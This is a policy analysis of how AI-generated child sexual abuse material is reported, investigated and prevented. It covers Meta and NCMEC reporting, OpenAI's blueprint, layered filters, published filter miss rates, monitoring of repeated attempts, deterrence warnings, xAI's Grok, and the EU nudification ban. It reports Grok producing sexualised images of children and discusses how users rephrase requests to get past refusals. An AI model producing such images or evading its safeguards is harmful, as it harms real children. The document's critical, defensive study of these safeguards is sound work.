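Automated detection caused at least some of the trouble. Meta acknowledges that police and NCMEC received a surge of duplicate and near-duplicate reports in mid-2025, after the company expanded its scanning of Instagram. It says it has fixed the fault. Police also told Meta that they had too few people to check on a child's welfare based only on its software's guess that a user was under 18. Since December 2025, Meta has marked reports in which the software classifies a user as a child but the user claims to be an adult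 and nothing in the conversation or profile settles the user's age.

Meta blames part of the load on the REPORT Act, which it supported. To reduce the load, Meta and NCMEC created a new category in September 2025 for reports of sexual messages to a child without aggravating factors. NCMEC's coding error sent these reports straight to the task forces. If Meta's figures are right, they made up nearly half of the non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces for roughly four months, although both organisations had agreed that police didn't need to see them first.

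Meta had an incentive to point to NCMEC's mistake, but its reply is compatible with the complaint. Meta's software produced more low-priority reports than police could use, and NCMEC then misdirected many of them.

The law encourages companies to over-report. They can be punished for knowingly failing to report but not for sending a useless report, so sending a doubtful tip is legally safer than withholding it.

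Filtering can also set aside a report about a child in danger. An obscene message to a child can be an isolated insult or the beginning of grooming, and a few lines of text may not show which. Meta plans a broader change that will send fewer low-priority reports to the task forces. To know whether the change is safe, somebody would have to fully investigate a sample of the diverted reports and see how many concern a child in serious danger, because a drop in the number of tips reaching the police wouldn't show that.

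### Finding out whether there is a child

When an image is new, investigators first check whether police have already identified the child. NCMEC's Child Victim Identification Program keeps records of identified children. If the child isn't among them, investigators can look for clues to where and when the picture was taken, such as the room, the objects in it or the file's metadata, and combine them with what the company reported about the account.

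Generative AI can undermine each step. A model can generate a new scene showing a child whom police rescued years ago, so that the abuse seems to have resumed. It can also put an unidentified girl's real face in a room that doesn't exist, so her face can help investigators identify her but the background misleads them. If the whole image is synthetic, every clue in it may be useless, though the account details still lead to a suspect.

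Prosecutors and legislators often warn that police may search for a child who doesn't exist. The risk is plausible, but no such search appears to have been publicly documented. Some may still have happened, since police have little reason to publicise wasted work. The opposite error, dismissing a real child as synthetic, would be even harder to discover because the case would stay closed.

In one public case, in Parkland, detectives came to believe that the suspect had used photographs of children he knew. Many of the victims NCMEC has identified also knew the offender. So an image that looks synthetic can be a good reason to ask which children the suspect lives with, teaches or photographs.

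A child can also need help when the image is known to be fake. NCMEC describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture, so the offender made one with AI and threatened the child with it. An officer who gave synthetic images a low priority might leave such a report until last while the blackmail continued. It would be better to sort reports by whether a real child is at risk, and the account, the conversation and the suspect's circumstances may be more reliable evidence of that than the image.

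Some victims report to NCMEC themselves, which makes a search for the child unnecessary. NCMEC received more than 5,700 such reports in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. They are a tiny share of all reports, but a child who comes forward can give her name and often the offender's, so nobody has to infer either from a picture.

### Whether better reports speed up identification

In the blueprint, OpenAI says that "higher-quality reporting accelerates victim identification". It gives no data or example to support this, and it doesn't estimate how much time a better report saves.

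When a report is complete, the investigator doesn't have to ask the company for more information, NCMEC can route the case immediately, and an urgent case can move to the front of the queue.

More detailed reports probably save the least time in recognised emergencies. Meta says it received more than 9,000 emergency requests from US authorities in 2024 and resolved them in an average of 67 minutes, and faster when they concerned child safety or suicide. So if police already know that a child is in danger, a missing detail may delay them by about an hour, at least with Meta. Missing detail does more harm when it keeps anyone from realising that a report is urgent, because then nobody asks for more information.

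NCMEC provides the best evidence for OpenAI's claim. After the eight companies in Senator Grassley's inquiry changed their reporting, NCMEC wrote that more usable reports were "enabling law enforcement to better investigate offenders and safeguard children", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. NCMEC's opinion is more credible because it handles the reports and has severely criticised the same companies. But its statement doesn't measure the improvement, and no published figures compare how long it took to find a child before and after the changes.

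Better reports may have only a limited effect. In the Parkland case, police took about two months to make an arrest after receiving the tip, even though xAI had already improved its reports. They may have spent that time on legal demands and careful work, or on other cases. If a task force can investigate only a fraction of its tips, better reports will mostly change which ones it chooses, which is valuable if it chooses those with a child in danger. The total number of children it finds will rise only if each case also takes less work.

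xAI's changes offer a good chance to test this. Most of its reports went from unusable to much fuller within a few months, so NCMEC and the task forces could compare similar cases from before and after. They would need to record when police first opened each report, when they identified a suspect, and when they located a child. They would also have to allow for xAI's old reports having reached them twice. Without such a study, OpenAI's claim is a reasonable expectation that nobody has shown to be true.

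### AI tools for investigators

Once police obtain a warrant, a company may hand over years of messages, and the few that identify a child can be hard to find. In November 2026, OpenAI announced training and software for child-safety police units. According to Newsroom America, the first tool will help investigators review long chat logs and the records companies provide in response to legal demands. It will identify possible connections, build timelines and link each finding to the source material. Access depends on the agency's authorisation and the programme's rules.

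Reading is a sensible place to start because it takes up a great deal of skilled time, and an officer can check a suggested connection by opening the message behind it. Other technology for this work is already in use. OpenAI's *Using AI to Protect Children Online* (2026), a page promoting a talk by Thorn's chief executive, credits Thorn's work for police with identifying and rescuing thousands of children worldwide. The page doesn't explain the count or estimate how many of the children police would have found without Thorn's work.

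Links to the source let an officer confirm that a message in the timeline exists, but they don't show her what the software left out. A missing message might name a second victim, or it might help the suspect, for instance by suggesting that someone else used the account. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence material evidence that favours the accused, and they can't rely on a summary to find it.

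A false connection can do damage earlier, if an officer copies it into a warrant application and police search the wrong person's home. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can have the evidence from a search thrown out if the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the warrant depended on it. An officer who never opened the underlying messages would find it hard to rebut a claim of recklessness. Agencies should require officers to read the original messages behind any claim they put before a judge. They should also keep a record of the software's version, instructions and output so that the defence can examine them.

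No published tests appear to measure how often OpenAI's tool misses a relevant message or suggests a false link. A useful test would run it on closed cases that investigators had already read in full, including some with coded language, several languages or an innocent suspect. It should also check whether the model refuses to process the material. General-purpose models are trained to avoid sexual content about children, and it would be dangerous if the tool skipped the worst messages without telling investigators.

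Privacy is a further concern because a suspect's records contain information about other people. They may include messages from relatives, medical details and the victim's own account of the abuse. Before uploading the records, an agency should know where the supplier stores them, which of its employees can see them, when it will delete them, and whether it may use them to train models. A supplier could avoid much of the risk by running the tool on a system that the agency controls.

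OpenAI's position is unusual because it could report a user to NCMEC, provide the user's chats under a warrant and supply the software that police use to analyse them. This needn't matter in most cases, but if the user had obtained abuse images from OpenAI's own system, the chats would also be evidence of the company's failure, and the defence or a victim's lawyer could fairly ask for somebody else to analyse them.

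Police interest in AI companies' records is growing. When investigators obtained the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, Stanford CIS (2025) predicted that other agencies would follow once they learned what such companies could provide. OpenAI reports that it received more than eleven times as many government requests in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024, although only 146 of the 2026 requests were for content. The Stanford article also includes a call for AI companies to limit the data they collect about users. That advice conflicts with the needs of investigators, who benefit when companies keep everything. A company could reduce the conflict by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping longer only those that a trained person has confirmed as evidence of abuse.

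## Building AI systems that refuse and respond

An AI company can prevent some abuse images from being made, which avoids the reporting and investigation that would otherwise follow. In the blueprint, OpenAI calls strong safety "a layered approach", meaning that each of several imperfect controls may stop what the others miss. For a developer, the layers come in roughly this order: the training data, the training that teaches a model to refuse, checks on requests and uploads, checks on finished images, monitoring of accounts, human review, and updates as misuse changes.

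The main earlier standard is Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Thorn wrote it with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that promotes responsible technology, and seven companies, including Hugging Face and Stability AI. It sets out nine principles, three each for developing, deploying and maintaining a model, then lists specific measures and estimates how much each would help. OpenAI has committed to these principles, but its blueprint covers only part of what the standard covers.

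| Layer | OpenAI's blueprint | Thorn's principles and measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | Avoid risky sources, remove and report CSAM, and separate pictures of children from adult sexual content |
| Testing before release | A request for legal protection, but no safeguard | Test throughout development, within the law |
| Requests, uploads and outputs | Detect high-risk prompts and refuse prohibited requests | Detect abusive content in inputs and outputs |
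| Repeated attempts | Detect probing, then slow down or escalate the user | Have an enforcement mechanism |
| Human review | Use it for high-confidence or high-impact cases | No separate principle |
| Origin of images | Sort material into AI, suspected AI and unknown | Build a mark of origin into images and videos |
| Messages to users | No specific measure | Show prevention messages to people who ask for CSAM |
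| Hosting other developers' models | Nothing | Assess models before hosting them |
| Updates | Track new misuse and adapt | Research new misuse and maintain the safeguards |

OpenAI gives more detail than Thorn on how to respond to a persistent user, but less on how to build the model. The blueprint's heading for this part includes "Safety-by-Design", but all five safeguards under it operate once people are using the system.

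### Training data

In *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it cleans its training data by avoiding and filtering out CSAM and other material that sexually exploits children. But the blueprint doesn't mention this practice, so another company could adopt all five safeguards and still train a model on whatever its software had collected from the web.

The best-known case of suspected CSAM in AI training data is LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train image models, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected CSAM images in the dataset, of which outside experts had confirmed about 1,000. Many links no longer worked by then, so the original number was probably higher.

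LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the list, withdrew it. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, including IWF. This helped developers who trained models later, but it couldn't change models already trained on the old list.

The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million of those in the dataset. Thiel thought that they probably had some influence on models, but that a model's ability to combine sexual content with pictures of children mattered too. Thorn gives two further reasons for removing them. A model may reproduce a particular abuse image from its training data, and it may produce abusive content in response to an innocent request. Removing them also matters regardless of what the model can do, because a company that downloads such a dataset makes another copy of images of a real child's abuse.

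Large companies have since done more checking, and Amazon's scans in 2025 found some CSAM among a great many false matches. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The protocol covers the whole life of a model, from training to the hosting of content.

Cleaning a dataset works best on known images, because hash matching can find them. Finding new ones requires a classifier, which will miss some. Thorn warned in 2024 that detection software might find more abuse images of light-skinned children than of dark-skinned ones, and OpenAI's own classifier later turned out to miss far more images of Black children than of others. If a developer cleaned a dataset with that classifier, a larger share of the images of Black children would probably remain.

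Removing CSAM from training data doesn't stop a model from combining what it learned about children with what it learned about adult sexual content. Thorn therefore wants developers, mainly those of open-source models, to keep these subjects apart in the training data. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add further checks, but someone who downloads an open model can remove them. Thorn acknowledges that very heavy filtering could make a model worse at harmless tasks.

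### Refusals and filters

After a model's initial training, the developer trains it further on examples of requests and acceptable responses. This teaches the model to refuse a direct request for a sexual image of a child, even without a separate filter. But refusal is a learned tendency, so the model may not refuse a request unlike those in its training.

OpenAI has also trained one version of its image generator to turn a prohibited request into a harmless picture. This often works well, since a user who asked for something slightly too violent still gets an image. It is less suitable for child exploitation, because a user who receives an innocent picture may think the system misunderstood him and try again, and he can later argue that he was never told his request was forbidden. The company should still record the request as an attempt and tell the user why he can't have the image.

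The next layer checks what goes into the model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), classifiers look at the text of a request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then examines all the text and images that the generator is about to use. For uploads, OpenAI also uses hash matching, Thorn's classifier and blocklists from partners such as IWF.

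These checks can block an abuse image or an explicit request before the system generates anything. They are less reliable with material that is harmless by itself, such as a photograph of a schoolgirl, which an adult may have an ordinary reason to edit. The system has to assess the photograph and the request together, and if the request is vague, it may not be able to predict what the result will look like.

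The system therefore also checks the finished image before showing it to the user. This catches prohibited pictures even when the request seemed innocent. The check's main weakness is judging age. A six-year-old is easy to recognise as a child, but nobody can reliably distinguish a picture of a 17-year-old from one of a 19-year-old, and a generated person has no real age to check. A strict developer can refuse sexual images of anyone who looks young, though this also blocks some pictures of adults.

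If a prohibited image gets through all these checks, a mark of origin can still help investigators. ChatGPT Images 2.0 attaches a record of origin to each image and adds an invisible watermark. According to Thorn, a developer might want both because the record can hold details such as the prompt, while a watermark usually shows only whether a certain tool made the image. Offenders may be able to remove either one. Thorn also recommends giving hotlines and police access to any tool needed to read the mark. OpenAI describes its watermark reader as "internal tooling", so NCMEC may have to ask the company about each image.

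### Test results for ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI published the system card in April 2026, the same month as the blueprint. The company tested the generator with difficult prompts written to produce images that break its rules, including its rules on violence and sexual content. Another AI model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then calculated how many of the prohibited images its checks would have caught.

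The generator has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about a request and can search the web before it draws.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
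| Prohibited images missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images per 1,000 generated | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Almost the same number of prohibited images got through per 1,000 generated in thinking mode as in the other mode. The filters missed a larger share in thinking mode, 12.5% compared with 3.9%, but the model made far fewer prohibited images in that mode. Training the model to respond safely and filtering its output can therefore partly substitute for each other. The prohibited images that remain in thinking mode are harder for the filters to catch, presumably because the model has already dealt with the obvious requests.

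The results also show why a developer needs both checks. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 prohibited pictures. The prompt check would have stopped 60 of them, leaving 27 to reach the user.

OpenAI reports that overall, 99.1% of output was safe in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. Those percentages include the many images that didn't break any rule, so they are less informative about the filters than the 96.1% and 87.5% figures. They also don't estimate how safe the output is in ordinary use, because most people don't write prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

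These figures combine all of OpenAI's policy categories, so the system might do much better or worse on child sexual abuse. The company says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but the card doesn't include their results. The reason may be partly legal, since a full test could itself be a crime, but OpenAI could at least publish results for the prompt check.

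The card also lacks a figure for harmless requests that the system refused, so readers can't tell whether the filter reached its 96.1% detection rate by blocking too many ordinary users' requests. And because an AI model judged the results, any prohibited image that it failed to recognise counted as safe. If the judge and the filter miss the same kinds of images, the real detection rate is lower than the published one. A sample judged by people would help show how large that problem is. OpenAI also recently began evaluating its safeguards by the risk of a harmful result instead of by matching a list of categories, so the new figures may not be comparable with those for older image models.

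For its October 2026 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is linked to the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Testers rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s because of failures such as not alerting parents when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, but it still refused explicit sexual roleplay. That is mildly encouraging about one safeguard against sexual exploitation, though the assessment doesn't measure whether an adult could produce abuse images.

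### Recognising repeated attempts

Even a small failure rate matters when someone can try repeatedly. Suppose a system misses one prohibited request in 100 and each attempt is independent. A person who makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of getting at least one image. If the company stops that person after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Limiting repeated attempts can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the filter.

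To do this, the company has to look beyond single messages. A monitoring system can give each request a risk score and add up the scores for a conversation or account. A request that closely resembles one the system has just refused can get a higher score than the same words from a new user. OpenAI says it uses "context-aware classifiers", which consider the surrounding conversation, along with wider monitoring for abuse. As the evidence grows, the system can respond more strongly. The blueprint suggests "friction, throttling, escalation": a warning or an extra step, then a limit on how many requests the person can make, and finally a referral to a human reviewer.

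Account monitoring misses people who spread their attempts over several accounts or services. OpenAI has investigators who look for banned users trying to return. In November 2026 the company said it had joined Lantern, the programme through which companies warn each other about suspected exploitation, according to Newsroom America. Those warnings could help OpenAI recognise someone who has been active elsewhere. Monitoring over weeks also requires the company to keep a record of what people typed, which is a loss of privacy for everyone else. It could reduce that loss by keeping full conversations only for users with high risk scores and storing just the scores for the rest.

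### Survivors, clinicians and teachers

A filter that looks mainly for words will flag requests from people who have been abused, and from people who help them, because they use many of the same words as offenders. A survivor may want help writing a statement for a court, a paediatric nurse may need to describe an injury, and a teacher may be preparing a lesson on how to recognise grooming.

Monitoring for repeated attempts can wrongly flag survivors of abuse. A survivor whose request is refused will probably rephrase it, perhaps several times and with more detail about what happened. A simple monitoring system could confuse this with what OpenAI calls "iterative refinement intended to bypass safeguards", when her persistence shows only that she wants an answer. However many requests are refused, a company should punish a user only if at least one of them clearly seeks exploitation.

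A nurse usually asks an AI system for medical or legal information, while an offender asks for sexual content. A model that reads the whole conversation should be able to tell them apart more often than a list of forbidden words can. It could also ask what the person needs before refusing, and help with the parts that are safe. But offenders can claim to be nurses, so stating a profession shouldn't unlock prohibited content. Survivors and professionals almost never need such content. They need the system to discuss abuse without sexualising it, and the rules can allow that for everyone.

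There are no good public figures on how often AI companies wrongly flag these groups. Companies could ask clinicians and survivors' organisations to write realistic requests, and could then publish how many their systems refuse. This test would need no illegal images, unlike a test of whether a model will make CSAM.

### Human review and updates

Human reviewers can correct many wrong flags, which is one reason the blueprint recommends them for high-confidence or high-impact cases. A trained reviewer can see that a detailed account of abuse is a survivor's own story. But OpenAI's staff see a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it, so their review reduces false alarms but doesn't find offenders the classifier missed. Searching for those offenders would mean reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, most of them private and innocent.

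If reviewers see only high-confidence cases, the uncertain ones are left to the software, although human judgement is most useful there. A sensible policy would require a person's decision before any report or permanent ban, whatever the classifier's confidence, and let the software handle refusals and short pauses.

Thorn warns that exposure to abuse material can cause lasting trauma, and recommends training and psychological support for moderators and testers. Companies that hire outside contractors should check that those contractors provide the same.

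Safeguards also need regular updates because users and models change, and they can't stop a kind of misuse that no one has noticed. OpenAI has seen people upload abuse images and ask its models to describe them, which a filter designed only to stop image generation would miss. Thorn recommends testing again whenever a model gains abilities that make it riskier, and feeding the results back into training, so that a request that got past one version is less likely to get past the next. The blueprint is vaguer. It calls for companies to "continuously evaluate emerging misuse patterns" and to get feedback from trusted partners where appropriate, but doesn't say how quickly they should fix a known fault.

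### The ChatGPT warnings

In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt someone looking for material that sexualises children, explain the consequences and point the person towards specialist support. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though the support remains available, according to Newsroom America. Unlike a simple refusal, the pause gives the person time to reconsider. Further violations can lead to longer restrictions and, eventually, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

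The new system seems milder than OpenAI's earlier policy. In September 2025, OpenAI said it reported "any user who attempts to generate or upload CSAM" and banned the account. It is unclear whether the warnings replace that rule for some attempts or apply only to lesser violations, such as a vague search for sexualised content. If a first attempt to generate CSAM now leads to a warning instead of a report, police may never hear about someone who is abusing a child. Using warnings only for doubtful cases would lose little and treat innocent users better, as long as OpenAI still reports clear attempts at once. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing which behaviour leads to each response.

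A mistaken warning can also harm the person who receives it. A survivor who asks for advice and is told to seek help for a sexual interest in children may not ask anyone again. The message should list sources of help for people who have experienced abuse as well as for people worried about their own behaviour.

OpenAI developed the approach with Protect Children, a Finnish charity, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that runs a helpline for people worried about their sexual thoughts or behaviour. It also consulted two academics, Joel Scanlan from the University of Tasmania and Caoilte Ó Ciardha from the University of Kent. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) suggests that Scanlan independently evaluated the ChatGPT messages, but Newsroom America refers to "a trial of deterrent messages", which could equally mean his earlier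 work on another website. No results for the ChatGPT warnings appear to be public.

### Whether warnings deter people

The best evidence comes from experiments with fake websites. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022) studied 528 people who were trying to enter a site that seemed to be for swapping sexual images, and randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

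| What people saw | Share who tried to enter the site | Difference from no warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | – |
| A text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal | 43% | 17 percentage points |
| The same warning with an animation | 38% | 22 percentage points |

The text warning therefore deterred more than a quarter of the people who would otherwise have continued. The animation may have worked slightly better, but with roughly 176 people in each group, the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews research on crime prevention, rates warning messages of this kind "Effective" based on more than one study.

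The experiments are unavoidably limited because researchers can't offer people real CSAM. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) instead used a site that claimed to show "barely legal" pornography. People looking for legal pornography may be easier to deter than people determined to find abuse images. The main outcome was also a single click, so nobody knows whether those who turned back went to another site later.

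Two projects have studied people who used search terms associated with CSAM. On Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymous Tor network, researchers observed almost 20 million searches over 140 days. More than 3 million, or about one in seven, contained known CSAM terms and triggered a message with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. The wording of the message affected how many people used the help. The randomised comparison was between different messages, so it is better evidence of the effect of wording than of how many people a warning stops.

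Pornhub tried a warning together with a chatbot on its British site. Searches for CSAM fell significantly and more people sought help, but the trial was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed to the fall. The Ahmia and Pornhub findings are closer to OpenAI's situation than those from the fake websites, because the users had typed in what they wanted.

Many ChatGPT users, unlike visitors to any of these sites, have accounts linked to an email address, a phone number or a payment card, so a warning that the company has noticed them is more credible than one from an anonymous search engine. Such a warning might be a stronger deterrent, but it might also lead people to switch to a model on their own computer, where nobody will warn them.

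Protect Children's *Online Warning Messages for CSAM Prevention* (2025), a review of research and practice in several countries, calls warnings promising but says that companies use them unevenly and that research gaps remain. The charity helped design OpenAI's messages, so it has some interest in their success. Safe Online (2026) is more cautious and says that little is known about how well search-engine warnings work. It adds that many messages address people with a sexual interest in children, although a significant number of those who view CSAM have other motives. An offer of therapy for paedophilia may mean little to a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate. ChatGPT could instead show him a message about the harm to her and the legal risk to himself.

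OpenAI is well placed to improve the evidence. It could randomly assign different warnings to users it has flagged, then compare how many try again within a month and how many follow the link to a support service. Every flagged user could still receive a warning. The results would exclude what people did on other services, but they would measure behaviour over weeks instead of a single click.

### What OpenAI asks of developers

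Many people use OpenAI's models through apps that other companies built. OpenAI says in its guidance for these developers that they are responsible for making sure their users obey the law, including laws on child sexual abuse. It suggests different measures depending on the developer's resources and the product's risks.

| Situation | Measures OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|
| Starting out | Ban child exploitation in the app's rules, let users report it, attach an identifier to each user, use detection tools, register with NCMEC, and decide who handles urgent cases |
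| Able to do more | Block known terms and web addresses, show warnings, and direct children to services that remove sexual images of them |
| Higher risk, such as image editing or livestreaming | Assess risks before launch, combine several kinds of detection, have people review serious cases, limit repeated requests, and test the safeguards regularly |

Without an identifier for each user, OpenAI may see thousands of people's requests arriving from a single developer, and can't tell whether 20 suspicious requests came from one person or from 20. OpenAI suggests that developers scramble each username or email address into a code before sending it, so that OpenAI can recognise the same user again without learning who it is. If the code belongs to someone misusing the app, the developer can look up the account and act. This also makes it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt the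 service for everyone else.

The developer often knows things that OpenAI doesn't. A dating app's records can show whether a user has been messaging teenagers, and a photo-editing app's records may show whose pictures he has uploaded before. OpenAI's filters might reasonably allow a request that would alarm someone who could see those records. An app therefore needs its own checks, even though OpenAI already screens its requests.

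OpenAI phrases most of this as advice. It tells developers not to wait until every tool is ready, which is sensible for a two-person company that might otherwise do nothing. But it also says only that developers of high-risk products "should consider" safeguards, and that its recommendations are not "a universal standard of care". An image-editing app could apparently launch without human review or limits on repeated requests and still comply. The binding part is OpenAI's usage policy, which lets it cut off a developer who fails to deal with persistent abuse. OpenAI could go further and give the riskiest products access to its image models only if they include the user identifier and have a working way to report to NCMEC. It already requires organisations that want its CSAM classifier to have a way to review and report what they find.

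## Open models, undressing apps and companies outside the framework

All five safeguards that OpenAI recommends for AI systems rely on a company that runs the model and can see how people use it. They don't cover someone who runs a model on his own computer. In practice, they also don't cover undressing apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, because the companies that make these apps earn their money by fulfilling such requests. Mainstream companies can also ignore the recommendations.

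### Where the images are made

There seems to be no reliable published estimate of how much AI-generated and altered CSAM comes from each of these three sources. Evidence exists for all three, but each kind of evidence mostly covers one source and misses the others.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model, run it offline and train it further. IWF warns that people can train such models on photographs of real abuse. An offender quoted in its March 2026 release was surprised at "just how uncensored" the technology is. This is good evidence that committed offenders value models without safeguards, but it can't show how common those models are, because people who discuss the subject on dark-web forums aren't typical of everyone who makes a fake nude.

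Reports to NCMEC have the opposite bias. They come almost entirely from companies, so they include people who misuse an online service but leave out those who generate images offline, unless they later upload them. The arrests described earlier in Florida, Pennsylvania and Tennessee all followed tips about Grok, possibly only because xAI was watching and reporting by then. They don't show that Grok is the main source of such images.

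Where a file turns up is also a poor guide to the kind of model that made it. IWF analysts find AI imagery on the dark web, on mainstream commercial platforms, and on chatbot services that encourage users to act out abuse, and an image on any of these could have come from any kind of model. Children who report suspected fakes of themselves usually can't know how the images were made.

| Where the image is made | Evidence that it happens | What the blueprint can reach |
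|---|---|---|
| A downloaded model on a private computer | Prosecutions such as *Anderegg*, and offenders' own conversations | Criminal law, and detection if the person puts the image online |
| An undressing app | Complaints from victims, and legislation in several countries | Criminal law; the safeguards only if the company gives up its main product |
| A mainstream AI service | Companies' reports, arrests and the Grok case | Everything, if the company chooses to act |

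These sources are also becoming harder to separate. According to IWF, single applications can now do what used to require several tools and some technical skill. Many more people can therefore commit the crime, but some of them may be easier to stop, because an application usually needs an app store, a search engine or a payment company to reach or charge its customers.

### What Grok allowed

xAI had full control of Grok and could have applied every safeguard in the blueprint. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give the chatbot a photograph and a few words, and it would alter the person in the picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes images of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes apparently being hurt. Ordinary photos that people had posted online were enough, according to Privacy International's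 *Collateral Damage*.

Vergnolle writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 CSAM images, but that number is an estimate, not a minimum. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had made in 11 days, then scaled up. The estimate therefore rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction.

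The group's definition is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. It counted "sexualised" images that appeared to show children, and included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Many such pictures are cruel but don't meet the legal definition of CSAM, so the estimate can't be compared with the IWF's 8,029 files for 2025, all of which assessors had judged criminal. The estimate does show that a single popular service can produce thousands of sexualised images of children within days.

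In January X said it had acted to stop users from making explicit edits. Ofcom, Britain's online services regulator, called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on xAI's platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited an earlier Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. Neither finding is specifically about children, so it remains unclear how well the changes protect them.

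### The investigations

The British investigation is the easiest to follow because the regulator, Ofcom, keeps a public record of it, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom opened the case on 12 January 2026 and narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. It stopped examining X's duties to keep children away from harmful content after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom says the fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports.

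After nine months, Ofcom had made no findings about illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a platform, or internet providers to block it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office opened a separate investigation.

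The European Commission is examining X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports. None mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform, and in one X rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a closely related system. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

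The Commission's case was still open in early December 2026. Its decision on whether the assessment must cover a platform's chatbot will matter for other companies, because a platform that can leave its chatbot out can avoid examining its riskiest feature.

xAI also faces lawsuits. According to Vergnolle, the claims include that it trained Grok on CSAM and that it left out "industry-standard guardrails". Both are allegations. She also links to a Le Monde report from March that French prosecutors suspect Elon Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

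### The European ban on tools

Until recently, EU law treated deepfakes mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law prohibited the tools used to make them (Euronews, 2026). On 2 December 2026, a ban on AI nudification apps began to apply under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament had approved the package containing the ban by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

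The ban prohibits companies from selling or launching undressing apps in the EU, along with any other AI system intended to make CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also applies to a general-purpose system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes a further condition, that the outcome doesn't require "significant technical modification".

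The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain how to read the law, give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. This makes much of what OpenAI recommends a legal duty, at least for companies that serve Europe. It also gives companies a reason to keep up with their competitors, because the standard rises with the state of the art.

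Belgium's digital minister backed what officials called the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). But the ban on intimate images may not cover much of what made Grok notorious. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts aren't visible and who aren't engaged in sexual activity, so it apparently doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini. The ban on CSAM uses the definition in a 2011 directive, which requires sexually explicit conduct or a depiction of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. A fake bikini picture of a child would often fall outside that definition too.

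Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under its list of prohibited practices. A developer's duty to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, since it cannot patch copies on other people's computers. It is hard to decide what counts as a "significant" modification. The developer should probably still be responsible if a user can switch off a filter in a few minutes, but it has a much better defence if the user has to retrain the model on illegal images. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, would be a good place to settle the cases in between.

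Stanciuc writes that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app to make this material. That seems too broad, because the AI Act places no obligations on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes such images at home would normally face their own country's criminal law instead.

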